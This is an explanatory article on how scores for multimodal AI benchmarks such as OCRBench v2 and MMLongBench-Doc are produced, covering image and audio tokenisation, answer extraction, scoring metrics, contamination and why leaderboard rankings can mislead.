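# Measuring multimodal AI models on document, audio and video benchmarks, and how leaderboard rankings can mislead

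## How a multimodal benchmark produces a score

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts inputs besides text, such as images, audio or video. Developers and researchers compare these models mainly by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with reference answers and a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by these scores.

Companies cite such rankings when they release a model. In April 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA released an omni-modal model, meaning one that takes text, images, video and audio together. Its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), places the model at or near the top of five leaderboards. OCRBench v2 tests the reading of text in single images, and MMLongBench-Doc contains questions about long documents. VoiceBench consists of spoken requests. WorldSense and Daily-Omni contain questions about short videos in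 which both picture and sound matter. Each ranking depends on a thousand or more model replies and many decisions about how to collect and mark them, so two laboratories can test the same model on the same benchmark in good faith and publish different scores.

### Images, sound and video as tokens

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each one into a long list of numbers. For an image or recording, a separate network called the encoder produces the lists of numbers, and a small connecting network called the projector converts them into the format the language model uses for text. The model then processes patches of the image or slices of the recording as additional tokens in the sequence.

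NVIDIA's model is a useful example because its report gives the quantities involved, though other models use different ones. The software divides an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels and assigns one token to each square. The minimum is 1,024 tokens, equivalent to an image of 512 by 512 pixels, and the maximum is 13,312, equivalent to a square image about 1,840 pixels wide. A further step reduces the count fourfold, so the language model receives between 256 and 3,328 tokens per image. An A4 page scanned at 300 dots per inch has about 8.7 million pixels, but the upper limit allows only about 3.4 million. The software has to shrink the page to roughly five-eighths of its width and height, and small print is the first text to become hard to read.

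Sound uses far fewer tokens. The software measures the strength of each frequency band every 10 milliseconds, and the encoder condenses eight of these measurements into one token. That makes 12.5 tokens a second, or 750 for a minute of speech.

Every model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, including the question and its own reply. NVIDIA's model has a window of 262,144 tokens, and video fills it quickly. The clips in WorldSense last 141 seconds on average, as Hong, Yan and colleagues report in *WorldSense* (2025). At 30 frames a second, a clip of that length has more than 4,200 frames. Even at the minimum resolution, which takes 256 tokens per frame, the clip would need over a million tokens. NVIDIA's model halves that total by merging every two frames into one, but the result is still about twice the size of the window.

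Evaluators usually rely on frame sampling, which means giving the model a limited number of still frames from a video. NVIDIA ran some of its video tests with 128 frames and again with 256. In a 141-second video, 128 evenly spaced frames are about 1.1 seconds apart, so the model misses any gesture that falls between two of them.

The same limit applies to long documents. *MMLongBench-Doc* (Ma, Zang and colleagues, 2024) uses PDF files that average 47.5 pages and about 21,000 tokens of text. The average document would take up about 158,000 tokens as page images at NVIDIA's highest resolution, and a 79-page document would exceed the context window. Whoever runs the test has to lower the resolution, leave out pages or accept that some documents do not fit.

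These limits also shape the tests. *VoiceBench* (Chen, Yue and colleagues, 2024) kept every spoken request to 30 seconds or less because some voice assistants could not process longer recordings. It also cut the options to four for one set of multiple-choice questions, since a model has to process all of them as audio.

### One question from document to leaderboard

One of the PDFs in MMLongBench-Doc describes a university campus. A question about it asks for the coffee shop nearest to location "J" on the campus map. The reference answer is "Ten Years After Café", and finding it requires a picture and a table, one on page 18 and the other on page 30. Human annotators wrote the questions and answers. For each question, they also recorded the answer's format, in this case a string of text, and the pages that contain the evidence.

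Laboratories may test models on different questions from the same benchmark, because benchmarks change after publication. Ma and colleagues' paper on *MMLongBench-Doc* lists 1,082 questions, while the project page lists 1,091. Some laboratories also run only part of a test. Chen and colleagues, who created VoiceBench, used all 636 requests in one of its components for their main results and a subset of 199 for their other experiments.

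The next step is to write the prompt, which combines the source material with the question and usually some instructions. Ma and colleagues took a screenshot of every page and gave all the images to the model. For comparison, they also ran text-only language models on the output of optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts pictures of text into text. A laboratory that repeats the test has to choose the resolution of the screenshots, the number of pages and the wording of the instructions. It could also add the OCR text to the images, but this would change the café question, because the model would receive the table as text. It would probably still need the image to read the map.

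The model then writes its reply. Many current models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out intermediate reasoning before answering. The tester decides whether to switch it on and how long the reasoning may run. In one comparison, NVIDIA allowed about 13,000 tokens of reasoning within a total limit of 16,384. If the limit is too low, the reply can break off before it names a café. Most models also generate text with some randomness, so a second run may give a different answer. Some laboratories report a single run, while others report the average of several.

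If the model writes two paragraphs about the map and the table and names the right café at the end, a program that compares the whole reply with the reference answer will mark it wrong. Most benchmarks therefore include answer extraction, which pulls a short, gradable answer out of the reply. Ma and colleagues use a second language model for this step, and laboratories can use different models for it. For multiple-choice questions, searching the reply for the chosen letter is often enough, and Hong and colleagues extract answers this way. The search pattern still matters, because a reply may mention option B only to reject it.

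Grading compares the extracted answer with the reference. MMLongBench-Doc does this with fixed rules that depend on the answer's recorded format, so its scorer treats an integer such as 1115 differently from a name. For names, a grader has to decide whether "Ten Years After" is correct when the reference also includes "Café". A laboratory that uses the official scorer adopts its decisions on such cases. A laboratory that writes its own rules or uses a judge model (a language model that grades another model's free-form answers) may decide differently.

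The café question is then averaged with the rest of the benchmark's 1,082 questions, so it moves accuracy by about 0.09 percentage points. The benchmark's leaderboard ranks models by accuracy, but Ma and colleagues lead their abstract with the F1 score, which balances wrong answers against missed ones.

When a benchmark has several parts, its overall score also depends on how they are combined. Daily-Omni's overall score gives every question equal weight. OCRBench v2 groups its English tasks under eight abilities and gives each ability equal weight, however many questions it contains. For VoiceBench, Chen and colleagues averaged seven component scores in 2024, while NVIDIA averaged nine in 2026, adding BBH and WildVoice. The two averages are not directly comparable, though both are called VoiceBench scores.

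The last step is to publish the score in a public table. The official *MMLongBench-Doc Leaderboard* lists 19 models. Its maintainers let developers test with either the benchmark's own code or a general-purpose toolkit, and they add a model when someone asks by e-mail. A model's rank therefore also depends on which other models people have asked them to add.

### Answer formats and chance level

A multiple-choice question offers a few options, one of which is correct. Grading is easy and leaves little room for dispute once the chosen letter is clear, but a model can be right by luck. The chance level is the average score from random guessing, which is 1/*m* with *m* options, or 25% with four.

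This changes how one should read the scale. Suppose a model can really answer a share *p* of the questions and picks at random on the rest. Its expected score is

*S* = *p* + (1 − *p*)/*m*.

With four options, a score of 60% corresponds to *p* = (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or about 47%. This is probably an overestimate, because a model that can rule out one or two silly options guesses better than chance. A score can also fall below the chance level, because a refusal or a reply from which the software can't extract a letter normally counts as wrong, while a random pick would sometimes be right.

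Free-form questions offer no answer options, so random guessing earns almost nothing. They are also closer to ordinary use, but a person or program has to recognise a correct answer in many wordings. Ma and colleagues criticised an earlier set of questions about financial reports because its open-ended reference answers meant that experts had to grade responses by hand. Their own reference answers are short and come in four formats (string, integer, float and list), which keeps rule-based grading feasible.

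Even on some free-form tests, a program can score well above zero without reading the documents. In MMLongBench-Doc, 223 of the 1,082 questions deliberately have no answer in the document, and the correct response is to say so. A program that always replied "not answerable" would reach an accuracy of 20.6%.

### Public and private test sets

Most benchmark makers publish their questions and reference answers so that anyone can repeat a test and find errors in it. But developers train their models on text and images collected automatically from the web, which can include the published questions. Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or source material in a model's training data, and it can make a score reflect memorization rather than ability.

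The standard defence against training on test questions is to keep a test set private. *OCRBench v2* (Fu, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) has 10,000 public questions and another 1,500 unreleased images that cover the same 23 tasks. Its makers report results on the private images through their own leaderboard, but outsiders have to trust reference answers they cannot inspect. If a company reports an OCRBench v2 score from an in-house run, the score can only come from the public questions.

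### The evaluation harness

Most laboratories use an evaluation harness, software that feeds questions to a model, collects its answers and scores them, so that they don't have to program all these steps again for every benchmark. The common harnesses for multimodal models are VLMEvalKit and lmms-eval, both open source. NVIDIA used VLMEvalKit for its image, audio and video tests and a different harness for text.

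A harness sets defaults for many of the choices above, including the prompt wording, the extraction method and the scoring script. Two laboratories that use the same version with the same settings avoid much of the accidental variation between their results. But two harnesses can implement the same benchmark differently, and the benchmark's original code may differ from both. A reported WorldSense score is therefore incomplete unless it comes with the harness, its version and the settings.

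Researchers also disagree about what makes a test fair. Some give every model identical settings, such as the same number of frames and the same prompt. This isolates the model as the cause of any difference in scores, but it can handicap a model built for other settings. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Daily-Omni*, instead ran each model according to its developers' official instructions. Hong and colleagues did the same for WorldSense, including when choosing video frames. As a result, models in the same table may have received different amounts of the video. This approach seems more informative for someone choosing a product, but when one model scores higher, the settings may be the reason rather than a better understanding of video.

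### The five benchmarks compared

The five benchmarks in NVIDIA's claim differ at almost every step. The figures for VoiceBench describe the version of 2024.

| Benchmark | Input | Number of items | Answer format | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCRBench v2 | Single images, with tasks in English and Chinese | 10,000 public questions; 1,500 private images | Mixed: options, short answers, transcripts, positions in the image, structured files | Rules, with six types of metric for different tasks |
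| MMLongBench-Doc | 135 PDF documents, as page images | 1,082 questions | Free-form: string, integer, float, list or "not answerable" | A language model extracts the answer; rules score it |
| VoiceBench | Spoken requests of up to 30 seconds | 5,783 requests | Mixed: open replies, short answers, options, refusals of harmful requests | Judge model for open replies; mostly rules for the rest |
| WorldSense | 1,662 video clips with sound | 3,172 questions | Multiple choice | Matching extracts the option; comparison with the reference |
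| Daily-Omni | 684 video clips with sound, 30 or 60 seconds long | 1,197 questions | Multiple choice, chance level 25% | Comparison of the chosen option with the reference |

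## Reading text in single images with OCRBench v2

OCRBench v2 replaced a smaller benchmark, OCRBench, on which models had improved so quickly that it no longer separated them. *OCRBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) collected 1,000 questions from 29 existing datasets. The questions cover five tasks: reading words, answering questions about text in photographs, answering questions about documents, extracting fields such as the total on a receipt, and transcribing handwritten formulas. A reply earned one point if the reference answer appeared anywhere in it, so scoring needed no separate answer extraction.

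Google's Gemini led the first results with 659 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4V with 645. By early 2025 Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL had reached 88.8%, according to Fu and colleagues. The same model scored 96.4% on DocVQA, an older benchmark of questions about document pages, where people score 98.1%. When scores are this close to the maximum, a few mislabelled questions could decide which of two strong models ranks first.

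Yet the models read less well than these scores suggest. Liu and colleagues tested them on 3,000 images of ordinary words, then on images of the same words with the letters shuffled. The accuracy of the 2023 models fell by 57 percentage points on average, while that of the best specialised text-recognition software fell by only 4.6. One model read "Message" correctly but failed on "egaesMs". The models seem to have relied on learned vocabulary, which helps with most documents but not with serial numbers or unusual names.

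Fu and colleagues found a similar dependence on familiar material in InternVL3-14B, a newer open model. When they rotated the DocVQA images, its score fell from 90.9% to 35.2%. Straightening scans before giving them to the model would probably prevent much of this loss, but it would help less with photographs of packages and street signs, where text can run in several directions at once. The model also read common kinds of text correctly 79.1% of the time, but rarer kinds, such as dot-matrix print and partly hidden words, only 46.7% of the time.

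### The questions in version 2

Fu and colleagues built OCRBench v2 from 81 academic datasets and material of their own, including photographed receipts and Chinese exam papers with handwritten answers. The 10,000 public questions, 7,400 in English and 2,600 in Chinese, use about 9,500 images. The images fall into 31 scenarios, ranging in size from 1,238 schematic diagrams to 31 menus and 29 questionnaires. The team reviewed every item by hand and corrected errors in about 1% of the annotations.

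The 23 tasks belong to eight abilities:

| Ability | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Text recognition | Transcribe a word, a marked region or a whole page |
| Text referring | Give the position of a particular piece of text |
| Text spotting | Give the position and wording of every piece of text in the image |
| Relation extraction | Match labels with their values, as on a form or receipt |
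| Element parsing | Convert a table, chart, formula or page into structured code |
| Mathematical calculation | Solve a problem shown as an image, or count words and characters |
| Visual text understanding | Classify a document, or answer a question whose answer is in the image |
| Knowledge reasoning | Translate text, or answer questions that need inference or outside knowledge |

The Chinese part covers only five of these. It leaves out referring, spotting and calculation.

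Most of the tasks need more than a transcript. When Fu and colleagues ran ordinary OCR software on the English images and added its output to the prompts for Qwen2-VL-7B, the model's average score rose only from 51.4 to 51.8. Qwen2.5, a text-only model, scored 30.7 when it received the OCR output without the images. Raising InternVL2-8B's input resolution from 448 to 896 pixels made a bigger difference than adding the transcript did for Qwen2-VL-7B, improving its score from 35.3 to 39.4.

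### Six kinds of metric

Because bounding boxes and translated sentences need different scoring rules, Fu and colleagues use six kinds of metric. All are on a scale from 0 to 1, and they report the results as percentages.

For element parsing, the model writes a table or chart as HTML, Markdown or JSON. Each of these formats has a nested structure that one can draw as a tree, with the table at the top, its rows below and the cells below those. The tree edit distance (TED) is the smallest number of edits that turns the model's tree into the reference tree. Tree-edit-distance-based similarity (TEDS) relates this number to the size of the larger tree:

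TEDS = 1 − TED(*T*₁, *T*₂) / max(|*T*₁|, |*T*₂|),

where |*T*| is the number of nodes in a tree. A table with two rows of two cells has seven nodes. If the model leaves out one cell, a single edit repairs the mistake, and the score is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86.

Location tasks use intersection over union (IoU). The model gives the corners of a box around the text, in coordinates from 0 to 1,000, and the scorer compares this box with the reference box:

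IoU = area inside both boxes / area inside at least one of them.

Suppose a line of text is 100 units wide and 20 high, and the model draws a box of the right size 10 units too low. The overlap is 1,000 square units and the combined area is 3,000, so the IoU is 33%. Because lines of text are thin, a small vertical error lowers the IoU sharply. On questions that required both an answer and its position, InternVL3-14B answered 78.3% correctly, but its IoU was only 12.9%.

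For extraction, the scorer counts the label-value pairs that match the reference. Precision *P* is the share of the model's pairs that are correct, and recall *R* is the share of the reference pairs that the model found. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

If a receipt has four reference pairs and the model returns five, three of them correct, then precision is 0.60, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.67.

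Long transcripts receive the average of four measures. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, uses the shares *p*₁ to *p*₄ of the model's one-word to four-word sequences that also occur in the reference:

BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃*p*₄)^(1/4).

The factor *B* is 1 unless the transcript is shorter than the reference, in which case it lowers the score. METEOR, another translation metric, also accepts synonyms and words with the same stem. It gives recall more weight than precision and subtracts a penalty for broken word order:

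METEOR = 10*PR* / (*R* + 9*P*) × (1 − 0.5*c*/*m*),

where *m* is the number of matching words and *c* is the number of unbroken stretches they form. The third measure is F1. The fourth is the normalised edit distance, which is the number of single-character changes needed to correct the transcript, divided by the length of the longer text. Zero means a perfect match, so this measure has to enter the average as 1 minus the distance.

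If a sign reads "the shop opens at nine" and a model transcribes it as "the shop opens at five", the transcript scores 0.67 on BLEU, 0.70 on METEOR, 0.80 on F1 and 0.91 on the edit measure. The average is 0.77, which is fairly high even though the opening time is wrong.

Word counts earn partial credit according to the normalised L1 distance, which is the size of the error relative to the true count *C*:

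score = 1 − |predicted count − *C*| / *C*.

A model that counts 17 words on a sign with 20 words scores 0.85. A prediction of zero, or of at least twice the true number, scores 0. For questions about how often a character occurs, only the exact number earns credit.

The remaining tasks are question answering. Multiple-choice questions require an exact match. For other questions with reference answers of fewer than five words, Fu and colleagues kept the rule from the first OCRBench, which marks a reply correct if it contains the reference answer. This rule can be too strict or too lenient. Gemini once gave a date as "2 February 2018" where the image and the reference had "02/02/2018", and the rule marks such a reply wrong. It would accept a reply that lists three possible dates, one of them correct.

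OCRBench v2 scores longer answers by average normalised Levenshtein similarity (ANLS). Levenshtein distance is another name for edit distance. In the usual definition of ANLS, an answer scores 1 minus the normalised edit distance if that distance is below 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The benchmark then averages these scores over the questions. A 30-character answer scores 0.90 if three characters are wrong and 0 if 15 are wrong.

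### Equal weight for eight abilities

The English score is the unweighted mean of the eight ability scores, and the Chinese score is the mean of five. An eight-point gain in any one ability, whether transcription or locating text, therefore adds one point to the English score.

This matters most for text spotting. In the main English results of Fu and colleagues, 15 of the 18 models scored below 2 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0. A specialised program called TESTR reached 51.8, but its makers had trained it on one of the datasets that supplied the images. The general models did better than specialised ones at simple text recognition, where GPT-4o scored 74.1 and the best of five specialised recognisers scored 62.4.

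Some of the near-zero scores in spotting probably reflect the prompt more than the models' ability to find text. The standard prompt requires a plain list of numbers scaled from 0 to 1,000, while Qwen2.5-VL has its own format for boxes, with labelled fields and a different coordinate system. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 1.2 on public text spotting with the standard prompt, but 51.6 when the prompt used the model's own format, as Fu and colleagues report on their leaderboard page.

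The new figure would raise Qwen2.5-VL-7B's English average from 46.7 to 53.0. InternVL3-14B led the main results with 52.6, so changing the format of one of the 23 tasks would have put Qwen2.5-VL-7B first. The comparison would be fair only if the other models also received prompts in the formats that work best for them, and some of them might gain as much.

### Public and private images

Fu and colleagues collected the 1,500 private images from printed books, e-books, scans and web pages, and labelled them by hand. They say in their paper that they will not release these images, to guard against contamination. But a June 2025 entry in the news list on the project's OCRBench code page announces the release of the private dataset. The entry may only mean that the team had begun to publish results on it.

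The team describes the trends and model rankings on the two sets as consistent. The table shows the seven models with the highest public English averages among the 18 in the paper's main results, and their scores give a more mixed picture:

| Model | English, public | English, private | Chinese, public | Chinese, private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 52.6 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.9 | 51.6 | 43.1 | 55.5 |
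| Ovis2-8B | 47.7 | 46.1 | 49.2 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.7 | 41.8 | 55.6 | 49.5 |
| Step-1V | 46.7 | 46.8 | 42.6 | 53.4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.5 | 47.6 | 32.2 | 45.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 45.2 | 47.5 | 39.6 | 48.4 |

InternVL3-14B ranks first on the public English questions but ties with Step-1V for fourth on the private ones, behind Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones:

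ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. For the 18 models in the main English results, the squared differences add up to 87.5 and ρ is 0.91. For Chinese it is 0.90. These are high values, and they support the team's description as far as the whole field is concerned.

But much of the agreement comes from weak models that score badly on both sets. Among the ten models with the highest public English scores, out of these 18, the correlation is only 0.53. Correlations usually fall over a narrower range of scores, so the drop doesn't indicate a defect in the benchmark. But it does make the public ranking a poor guide to which strong model will do best on new images.

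The changes may be due to differences in difficulty between the public and private images. On the private images, 13 of the 18 models scored lower in English, but 15 scored higher in Chinese. Difficulty also seems to vary by task, since InternVL3-14B dropped from 38.4 to 21.0 in English element parsing but rose from 38.4 to 59.5 in calculation. If the private set is harder in some tasks and easier in others, models with different strengths will change places even if none of them had an unfair advantage.

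Another possible explanation is that some models trained on data similar to the public images. Those images come largely from well-known datasets, and a developer who trains on other receipts from the same collection gains an advantage without using the test images. Fu and colleagues suggest that a lack of training on similar data may make the private images harder. The English results fit this explanation fairly well, because 12 of the 13 open models lost points, while four of the five closed models gained and the fifth, Gemini 1.5 Pro, lost only 0.3. In Chinese, however, 10 of the 13 open models gained, which fits the explanation badly.

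The largest discrepancy is in Chinese text recognition, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B falls from 75.3 on the public images to 24.4 on the private ones. Harder images can't be the whole reason, because InternVL3-14B falls only from 66.2 to 62.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro rises from 52.5 to 71.4. The older Qwen2-VL-7B also drops, from 51.3 to 23.7, so the cause may be something the two Qwen models share, such as their training data or a tendency to format Chinese transcripts in a way that the scorer rejects. A later Qwen model, Qwen3-Omni, does not have this problem and scores 71.0 on the private images.

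Chance also affects the scores, because 1,500 images spread over 23 tasks is only about 65 per task. Nearly all the private scores for Chinese text understanding are even whole numbers, which suggests that this ability is tested with just 50 questions, each worth two points.

A more direct test of familiarity would compare a model's scores on new images from the same datasets with its scores on similar images from unrelated sources. If the model did well on the first group and badly on the second, familiarity with the sources would be the more likely explanation.

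### The best scores in 2026

The model scores in the 2025 paper are now largely outdated. Its best private English score was 51.6, from Gemini 1.5 Pro. On Fu and colleagues' private leaderboard, the top English score had risen to 62.2 by September 2025 and to 68.1 in the March 2026 edition. KDL Frontier, a closed model from Korea Deep Learning, leads that edition, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni is second with 65.8. In Chinese, TeleMM-2.0 leads with 66.2, the same score that put it first in September 2025, and NVIDIA's model is eleventh with 59.0.

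Companies publish most of the available scores on the public questions, and they do so for their own models. LLM Stats' *OCRBench-V2 (en)* page, which collects these scores, listed 12 models in June 2026. The best English score was 68.4, from Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking. KDL Frontier scored 68.1, but it answered different questions, so comparing the two scores is of little use in judging which model reads better.

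The equal weighting of abilities has more influence on the ranking now that some models can locate text. The top 16 models in the private English table of March 2026 all score between 88 and 94 on relation extraction, so this ability hardly separates them. Their text-spotting scores range from 1.7 to 80.8. The last column below gives the mean of the six abilities other than referring and spotting, calculated from the leaderboard's figures:

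| Model | English, private | Text referring | Text spotting | Mean of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDL Frontier | 68.1 | 60.8 | 67.2 | 69.4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 65.8 | 56.2 | 54.2 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 63.4 | 65.9 | 80.8 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.3 | 45.8 | 13.4 | 69.2 |
| GPT-5 | 55.5 | 28.2 | 6.5 | 68.3 |

KDL Frontier is more than 12 points ahead of GPT-5 overall, but only about one point ahead without the two location abilities. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranks third because of its scores on those two abilities. The overall ranking therefore greatly exaggerates the difference between KDL Frontier and GPT-5 for someone who wants to extract figures from invoices. The location scores matter a great deal to someone who needs to highlight a clause on a scanned page, but it would be wise to repeat the test with each model's own coordinate format first. Fu and colleagues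 invite developers to submit results with adapted prompts, and their table does not mark which entries used them.

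## Questions about long documents in MMLongBench-Doc

In OCRBench v2, the model receives the image that contains the answer. A question about an annual report or a product manual is harder, because the model also has to find the right page and sometimes combine facts from several pages. MMLongBench-Doc tests both skills. In the version with 1,082 questions, 45.7% need evidence from one page, 33.7% need evidence from several pages, and 20.6% have no answer in the document.

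### Documents and questions

Ma and colleagues collected PDFs of seven types, including research reports, financial reports, academic papers and guidebooks. The first version had 130 documents, 76 from four older datasets and 54 new. Ten annotators, all with a doctorate or studying for one, were advised to spend 60 to 90 minutes on each document. They removed 46% of the 425 questions that came with the older datasets, revised another 32% and wrote more than 900 new ones.

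In the first version, 36% of the answerable questions relied on evidence in running text, 34% on images, 26% on tables, 21% on charts and 15% on page layout. The shares add up to more than 100% because some questions need several kinds of evidence.

The team then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for bad questions. They first asked it every question without the document and deleted the 85 that it answered correctly. Next they supplied the documents, and whenever GPT-4o disagreed with the reference answer, they sent the question back to its annotator. This second check exposed annotation errors in 13.8% of the questions. The procedure could favour GPT-4o, since a wrong reference answer was more likely to go uncorrected if GPT-4o agreed with it. Ma and colleagues put the effect at 1.1 percentage points at most, much less than GPT-4o's lead over the other models they tested.

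### Scoring rules for each answer format

The original prompt asks for a concise answer and does not mention that some questions are unanswerable, so a model has to decide when to decline without that hint. GPT-4o then extracts a short answer from the reply. It writes "Not answerable" if the reply says the document lacks the information, but "Fail to answer" if the reply says only that the pages are unreadable. Without this distinction, a model that received blurred pages would earn credit on every unanswerable question.

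A fixed rule then scores the extracted answer between 0 and 1:

| Format | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | Exact match | 2 instead of 3 authors: 0 |
| Float | Correct if within 1% of the reference | 17.86 instead of 17.85: 1 |
| String | Exact match for dates, telephone numbers, web addresses and the like; otherwise ANLS with a threshold of 0.5 | "Ten Years After" instead of "Ten Years After Café": 0.75 |
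| List | 0 if the number of elements is wrong; otherwise the lowest score of any element, after sorting | Two of three apps: 0 |

The list rule is strict. GPT-4o once scored zero after naming two of the three apps that appeared on both of two pages. The string rule can give too much credit because it compares only spelling. Answering "northwest" instead of "northeast" would score 0.78, slightly more than the shortened name of the café.

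Ma and colleagues checked 100 replies from each of two models by hand and disagreed with the automatic result on six replies from one model and four from the other. Six of these ten errors occurred when extracting the answer from the reply.

### Accuracy, F1 and the choice to decline

Generalised accuracy is the mean score across all questions. It is called "generalised" because the score for a question can be a fraction. An unanswerable question scores 1 if the model declines to answer and 0 if it answers.

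For the generalised F1 score, answerable questions count as positives and unanswerable ones as negatives. Let *A* be the number of answerable questions, *R* the number of questions that the model attempts, and *C* its total credit on the answerable ones. Recall is then *C*/*A* and precision is *C*/*R*, which gives

F1 = 2*C* / (*A* + *R*).

A correct refusal adds a full point to the accuracy total but nothing to *C*, and it helps F1 only by keeping *R* low.

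Suppose a model can find the answers to 430 of the 859 answerable questions. The table shows how its scores depend on what it does with the rest, assuming for simplicity that all its guesses are wrong:

| Behaviour | Correct answers | Attempts | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declines whenever it finds no answer | 430 | 430 | 60.4 | 66.7 |
| Guesses whenever it finds no answer | 430 | 1,082 | 39.7 | 44.3 |
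| Also declines 230 questions it could have answered | 200 | 200 | 39.1 | 37.8 |
| Always declines | 0 | 0 | 20.6 | 0 |

The guesser and the overcautious model have almost the same accuracy but different F1 scores. Wrong guesses can lower both metrics, though at different rates. An extra guess raises F1 on average if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1, so a model with an F1 of 60% benefits from any guess with a better than 30% chance of being right. A guess raises accuracy on average only if it is more likely to be right than the question is to be unanswerable.

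In the 2024 results, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked above GPT-4o on accuracy (31.2 to 30.1) but below it on F1 (24.8 to 30.5) when both models read OCR text. Gemini declined to answer 73.4% of the unanswerable questions, and GPT-4o declined only 18.6%. Accuracy includes credit for declining these questions, so how much this helped Gemini depends on their share of the benchmark, which its makers chose. For someone whose own questions nearly always have answers, F1 or accuracy on the answerable questions alone is more useful.

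A developer can also use the prompt to change how often a model declines to answer. *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) describes tests of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, with and without an instruction to reply "Not answerable" when the evidence is missing. The instruction raised correct refusals from 45.5% to 74.6% of the unanswerable questions, but it also raised false refusals from 6.2% to 27.7% of the answerable ones. Weighting the results by the number of questions of each kind gives an overall accuracy of 50.9% without the instruction and 48.8% with it. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, overall accuracy was 60.3%.

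### Page images and extracted text

In 2024, most multimodal models did worse with pictures of the pages than text-only models did with OCR output. Ma and colleagues tested four commercial model families both ways, and their F1 scores were:

| Model (2024) | Page images | OCR text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44.9 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4V / GPT-4 Turbo | 31.2 | 25.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.6 | 24.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 18.1 | 24.5 |

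The best open multimodal model scored 13.0, against 24.7 for the best open text model.

These results are now out of date, and they probably reflect the input limits of the time more than any inherent weakness of images. The open multimodal models could not handle dozens of separate images, so the team merged all the pages of a document into at most five. Claude received at most 20 images. Much of the small print must have become illegible. The text models were also at a disadvantage, because OCR loses charts and photographs and the team cut off texts that exceeded a model's limit.

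The experiments in *Locating Failure in Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* give a more recent comparison. Qwen3-VL-8B received only the pages that contain the evidence, in one of several forms. The table shows its accuracy on the answerable questions, as graded by a judge model:

| Input | All | Text | Tables | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text stored in the PDF | 31.9 | 39.2 | 40.6 | 18.5 |
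| Text from a document parser | 38.8 | 47.8 | 48.4 | 19.1 |
| Page images | 45.6 | 44.3 | 37.8 | 43.3 |
| Parser text and page images | 52.5 | 55.3 | 48.4 | 45.5 |

Models now score higher overall with page images than with parsed text, mainly because of charts and figures, but they still do better with text on tables. Low image resolution explains part of the gap on tables. The software shrank each page to about half a million pixels, roughly an eighth of the pixels in an A4 page scanned at 200 dots per inch. When the limit rose from about 310,000 to 750,000 pixels, accuracy on tables improved by 17.1 points with images alone, but didn't improve when the model also had the parser's text.

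Supplying both text and images is therefore the safest choice for someone building a document system. When the model also receives the images, the text stored in the PDF, which is easy to extract, is nearly as useful as the parser's output, with an overall accuracy of 51.6. On a leaderboard, however, a model that received both text and images has an advantage over one that received only images.

### Retrieving pages first

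Many systems no longer give the model the whole document. A separate program, the retriever, ranks the pages by relevance to the question, and the model reads only the top few. Tong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found some form of retrieval in about 80% of the methods they covered in *A Task-Centric Survey of Long-Document Visual Question Answering*.

Ma and colleagues had already measured how much a perfect retriever could help by giving models only the evidence pages. GPT-4o gained about 10 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro more than 20. Gemini still reached only about 40%, so failing to find the right pages did not explain all of its errors.

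Real retrievers miss some of the evidence pages. In the 2026 experiments, the best of six retrievers found 81.0% of them in its top five results and 87.9% in its top ten, compared with 58.1% and 68.1% for the keyword method BM25. On questions that need several evidence pages, removing one page cut Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 39.2% to between 15.9% and 18.5%, depending on which page was missing.

Retrieving more pages can lower accuracy. The team kept all the evidence pages and added up to 18 others that the retriever rated as relevant. Accuracy fell from 54.4% to 43.2%, with the largest drop after the first three additions. Every step also corrected some wrong answers, so a small change in the average hid a larger number of changed answers.

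Combining evidence is still hard for larger models. Given the right pages, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL answered 74.4% of the questions that needed one piece of evidence but only 49.9% of those that needed several. The gap was about as wide for the 2-billion-parameter version.

A score obtained with a retriever reflects the retriever as well as the model, so it is a poor basis for comparing that model with one that was given every page.

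### Three question sets and a similar name

Three sets of questions have circulated under the name MMLongBench-Doc:

| Questions | Documents | Average pages | Several pages needed | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,062 | 130 | 49.4 | 33.2% | 22.8% |
| 1,082 | 135 | 47.5 | 33.7% | 20.6% |
| 1,091 | 135 | 47.5 | 33.0% | 22.5% |

The accuracy of a program that always declines to answer therefore changes by about two points between versions. GPT-4o's published F1 score rose from 42.7 on the first version to 44.9 on the second.

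The reported number of questions still varies. *Sculpting the Vector Space* (2026) describes the benchmark as having 1,082 questions, while the experiments with Qwen3-VL-8B used the set of 1,091. The metric also varies. *Internalized Reasoning for Long-Context Visual Document Understanding* (2026) uses F1 instead of the official leaderboard's accuracy. Readers need to know both the number of questions and the metric to compare scores.

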